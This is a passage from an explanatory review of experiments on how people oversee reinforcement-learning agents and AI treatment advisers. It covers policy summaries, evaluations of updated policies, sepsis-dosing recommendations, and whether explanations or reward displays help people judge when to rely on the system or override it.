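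People can't judge when to rely on an agent and when to step in without some idea of what it is about to do, and there may be no time to explain each decision as it happens. The researchers therefore show people a summary of five recorded episodes beforehand. To choose the episodes, software trains a small model to imitate the agent using only a candidate set of five, then measures how well the model predicts the agent's actions in other episodes.

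They tested the summaries with 160 people and a simulated car. The car drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. People watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary, then saw pairs of paused scenes and picked the one in each pair where they would take over. Those who had watched the high-scoring summary made better choices (p = .02).

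Everyone saw some kind of summary, so the experiment shows that the choice of episodes matters, but not how much a summary helps compared with none. People also had to pick one scene from each pair, so they couldn't make one of the two possible mistakes, taking over too often.

Overseers also have to decide whether to accept a retrained agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people teach an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid. The researchers told everyone how they would score the agent: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for stepping in lava and −0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, people corrected the agent's moves, and the software offered a new policy that fitted their corrections. It chose from six policies that the researchers had trained with different reward weights, so an update could make the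 agent worse.

Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group saw them on the grid where they had just given corrections, another on a random grid, and a third on the grid where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically.

When an update made the agent worse on average across 18 grids, people who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original grid. An update can improve the agent on the grid that prompted the corrections and harm it elsewhere, so even careful people could choose wrongly after seeing the original grid. They were better than the other group at recognising an improvement on the original grid (89.8% against 77.7%). The two groups were about equally satisfied with what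 they had seen.

Finally, people chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. Among people who had seen the largest differences, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = .006), as one would expect if their reliance was calibrated. The other groups showed no such gap.

All the participants knew the scoring rule, which is the reward in its most readable form. Knowing it was evidently not enough to judge a policy, since their success depended so much on which grid they saw. A hospital could copy the method by showing nurses the old and new robots in the ward where they differ most. But the software used the correct reward to find the most informative grid. A hospital with a faulty reward might pick the wrong ward, or see a high score for the worse robot.

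Choosing an agent for a job can be harder than understanding the agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates altered game screens that show what would have to change for an agent to act differently. Suppose Pac-Man avoids the shortest route to a pill. If Pac-Man takes that route on an altered screen with no ghost, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

The researchers used three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards: the game's usual points, points for power pills alone, and a point for each step survived. People had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent. The 23 people who saw the new method's altered screens answered correctly for 1.65 of the three agents on average, compared with 0.8 for the 30 people who saw only the original screens (p = .001).

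People then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score the most points or to survive the longest. The altered screens made no significant difference in this task. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to know which strategy works in the game. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can score more by hunting blue ghosts. Similarly, a nurse may know that one robot avoids crowds and another hurries, but not which will deliver more medicines by noon.

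### Doctors and a treatment adviser

Intensive-care doctors have taken part in much higher-stakes experiments about treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they often disagree about the doses. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system, learned to recommend doses from the records of about 17,000 patients. It sorts patients into 750 states and estimates a Q-value for each of 25 dose combinations. Its reward depends on whether the patient survives.

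In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 doctors each prescribed doses for 16 patients. For some patients, they saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw other doctors' doses, an AI system's suggestion, or the suggestion with a list of the data that had influenced it most.

The bare suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted them by 85. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same average amount in both cases. Doctors spent about 79 seconds on each patient with the bare suggestion and 83 with the explanation, so they can't have studied the explanation for long. Their ratings of the explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. Because there is no agreed right dose, the experiment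 measured how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether they were right to follow it.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 clinicians each thought aloud while treating four patients, using a rebuilt version of the same system. The researchers picked cases where the system's recommendation differed from what clinicians had usually done. Each participant treated one patient without advice, one with only a recommendation, and one with a recommendation and a chart of the patient data behind it. For the last patient, they saw a bar chart ranking five treatments by Q-value, coloured to show how often clinicians had chosen each one.

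The charts made clinicians feel more confident, especially the chart of patient data. But when clinicians received the system's advice, their decisions fully matched it about 42% of the time whether or not they saw a chart, compared with 33% when they received no advice. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice may have affected these figures.

Half of the 24 clinicians, the largest group, followed some parts of the advice but not others, for example by giving the recommended fluid but holding back the drug. This helps to explain why clinicians with advice agreed less often with the choice that most senior doctors had made unaided (50%, compared with 63% without advice), yet rarely switched to the system's full recommendation. Of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six matched the system's.

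The chart of patient data also didn't explain the treatment. It showed why the software had put the patient in one of the 750 states, but not why a particular dose had the highest value in that state. One clinician rejected a recommendation after failing to see why low blood urea should favour fluid over vasopressors.

The Q-value chart was relevant to the treatment but easy to misread. One clinician asked whether a higher score meant that patients had had better outcomes, and concluded, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." The model had estimated the score from old records, and researchers have criticised such estimates because nobody has observed what happens when doctors follow the system's policy.

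Experiments with deliberately bad advice can show whether doctors intervene at the right times. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, all written by the researchers, and said whether they would stop the system from giving the recommended dose automatically.

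The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so about 13 of 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead and the doctors would have blocked about 44 of 152 safe ones. Including requests for a senior opinion, they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe recommendations. The acting nurse then tried to talk doctors out of their decisions and persuaded two junior doctors to let an unsafe dose through.

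The screen showed four explanations, including a sentence on how much higher the recommended treatment's Q-value was than those of the alternatives. Every doctor saw all four, so the experiment can't show whether they helped. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough for a doctor to reject from experience alone, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the 83%.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) got usable data from eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They also looked at the explanations slightly more often, but the difference wasn't significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a real one. If doctors were using the explanations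 to investigate suspicious advice, the effect was not large.

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay alert to over-reliance and step in.

A larger trial suggests that doctors can improve on poor advice without an elaborate explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 doctors six complex cases and one of three types of advice.

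Doctors who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although they would have been right only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Doctors who received less prescriptive advice were right 42.9% of the time. The researchers think a weak recommendation probably prompted doctors to reconsider their own assessment. If so, advice can help people even when they reject it, and counting accepted recommendations would miss that benefit.

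### Explanations in other kinds of AI advice

Outside reinforcement learning, explanations have often made people more likely to follow an AI system's advice without making them better at judging when it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested people on three sets of problems with an AI system about as accurate as they were. People with the system's advice did better than either people or the system alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

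Other experiments have found no effect on compliance. In Silva, Schrum and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 286 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a virtual agent. Some saw one of seven kinds of explanation, and some saw none. People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more, but explanations didn't change how often people took its suggestions. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the result wasn't caused by software generating poor explanations.

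Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI system. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference.

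What did matter was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

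These experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. A nurse who knows the ward well may therefore be a useful check on a delivery robot, but might do harm by overruling a system that usually makes better decisions. AI systems have improved greatly since the experiments, so overseers are now more likely to be supervising systems that usually make better decisions than they do.

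Explanations may work better if people learn the correct answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies, and only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. When people got explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero.

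This gap comes from comparing different studies, none of which varied feedback on purpose, so something else may account for it. The idea is still plausible, because someone who never finds out which explanations came with mistakes can't learn what a suspicious one looks like. A nurse could get this feedback from the robot's log at the end of a shift, but a doctor who changes a dose may wait days to see whether the patient recovers, and even then can't know what the other dose would have done.

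### The cost of checking

People may accept a wrong answer even when the explanation shows that it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation helps if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. If checking saves little or no effort, people may as well do the task themselves or accept the answer unchecked.

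In one study, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the system's path through the maze, either highlighted or written out as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

To illustrate the account with invented numbers, suppose a person loses 10 points for accepting a wrong exit. The system is wrong one time in five, so a person who accepts every suggestion loses an average of 2 points per maze. Checking takes the effort of following the path, plus the effort of solving the maze alone in the one case in five where the path is wrong.

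| Strategy | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the suggestion | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Solve the maze alone | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Check a highlighted path | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Check a written path | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 3.0 + 0.8 = 3.8 |

In an easy maze, people can solve the problem themselves, so the explanation makes no difference. In a hard maze, accepting the suggestion is better than solving the maze alone or checking a written path, but checking a highlighted path is better still. If the penalty for a mistake rose to 25 points, the expected loss from accepting would rise to 5 points, and even solving the hard maze alone would be worth the effort.

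The experiments mostly followed this pattern. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes (50 squares wide) but not in the easy ones (10 squares wide). They made no clear difference in the medium mazes, where the researchers had expected them to help. Written paths were no better than a suggestion with no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

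In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result fits the account well, because people could find the mistake at a glance.

The same reasoning may explain the results with doctors. A doctor who reads that blood pressure and urea influenced a recommendation still has to do almost all the work of finding the right dose to know whether the recommendation is good.

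### Is a short reward cheap to check?

A delivery robot's six reward rules take very little effort to use as an explanation, because they can be read in a minute and nobody has to reread them before every trip. But a nurse can't decide from the rules alone whether the robot should cross the corridor, and looking down the corridor is much easier for her than adding up six terms for each route.

Reading an agent's reward can do little to help a person judge a single decision, even when the reward is short. The AI Clinician's reward is about as short as possible, and most doctors would agree that its goal, survival, is right for most patients. But the hard part is forecasting which dose makes survival more likely, and a doctor can't check that forecast by reading the reward.

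Reward bars add up the rewards for the reader, which removes some of the effort of checking. But the highlighted paths worked because people could see a mistake in the explanation itself, and reward bars don't make that possible. A path through a wall is plainly wrong, but if a robot's comfort penalty is too small, its bars will still look orderly and will correctly show that the crowded corridor has the higher total. To notice the mistake, the nurse would have to know how large the comfort bar ought to be.

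A separate limit could make the mistake visible. Suppose the display showed "0.4 near-collisions expected, limit 0.1" beside the corridor route. The nurse could see that the route breaks the limit without weighing near-collisions against time or energy. This would work only if the forecast was accurate, and researchers would have to test whether nurses acted on the information.

Checking an explanation may be more worthwhile for the engineers and managers who approve a reward before the robot enters service. They would otherwise have to watch hundreds of trips, so reading six rules and comparing a few totals could save them a great deal of work. This difference in effort, like the difference in available time, is a reason to show them the full reward and show something simpler to the person ready to stop the robot.

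That prediction comes from maze experiments, because almost nobody has tested it on rewards. None of the experiments on learned policies, treatment advice or question answering compared how well people judged when to rely on the agent with and without an explanation of its reward. The closest explanations were the bar chart of Q-values, which showed totals rather than reward types, and the sentence about Q-value differences, which every doctor saw, so there was no comparison group. The Sudoku robot explained parts of its reward, but it was always right, so nobody had a reason to overrule it.
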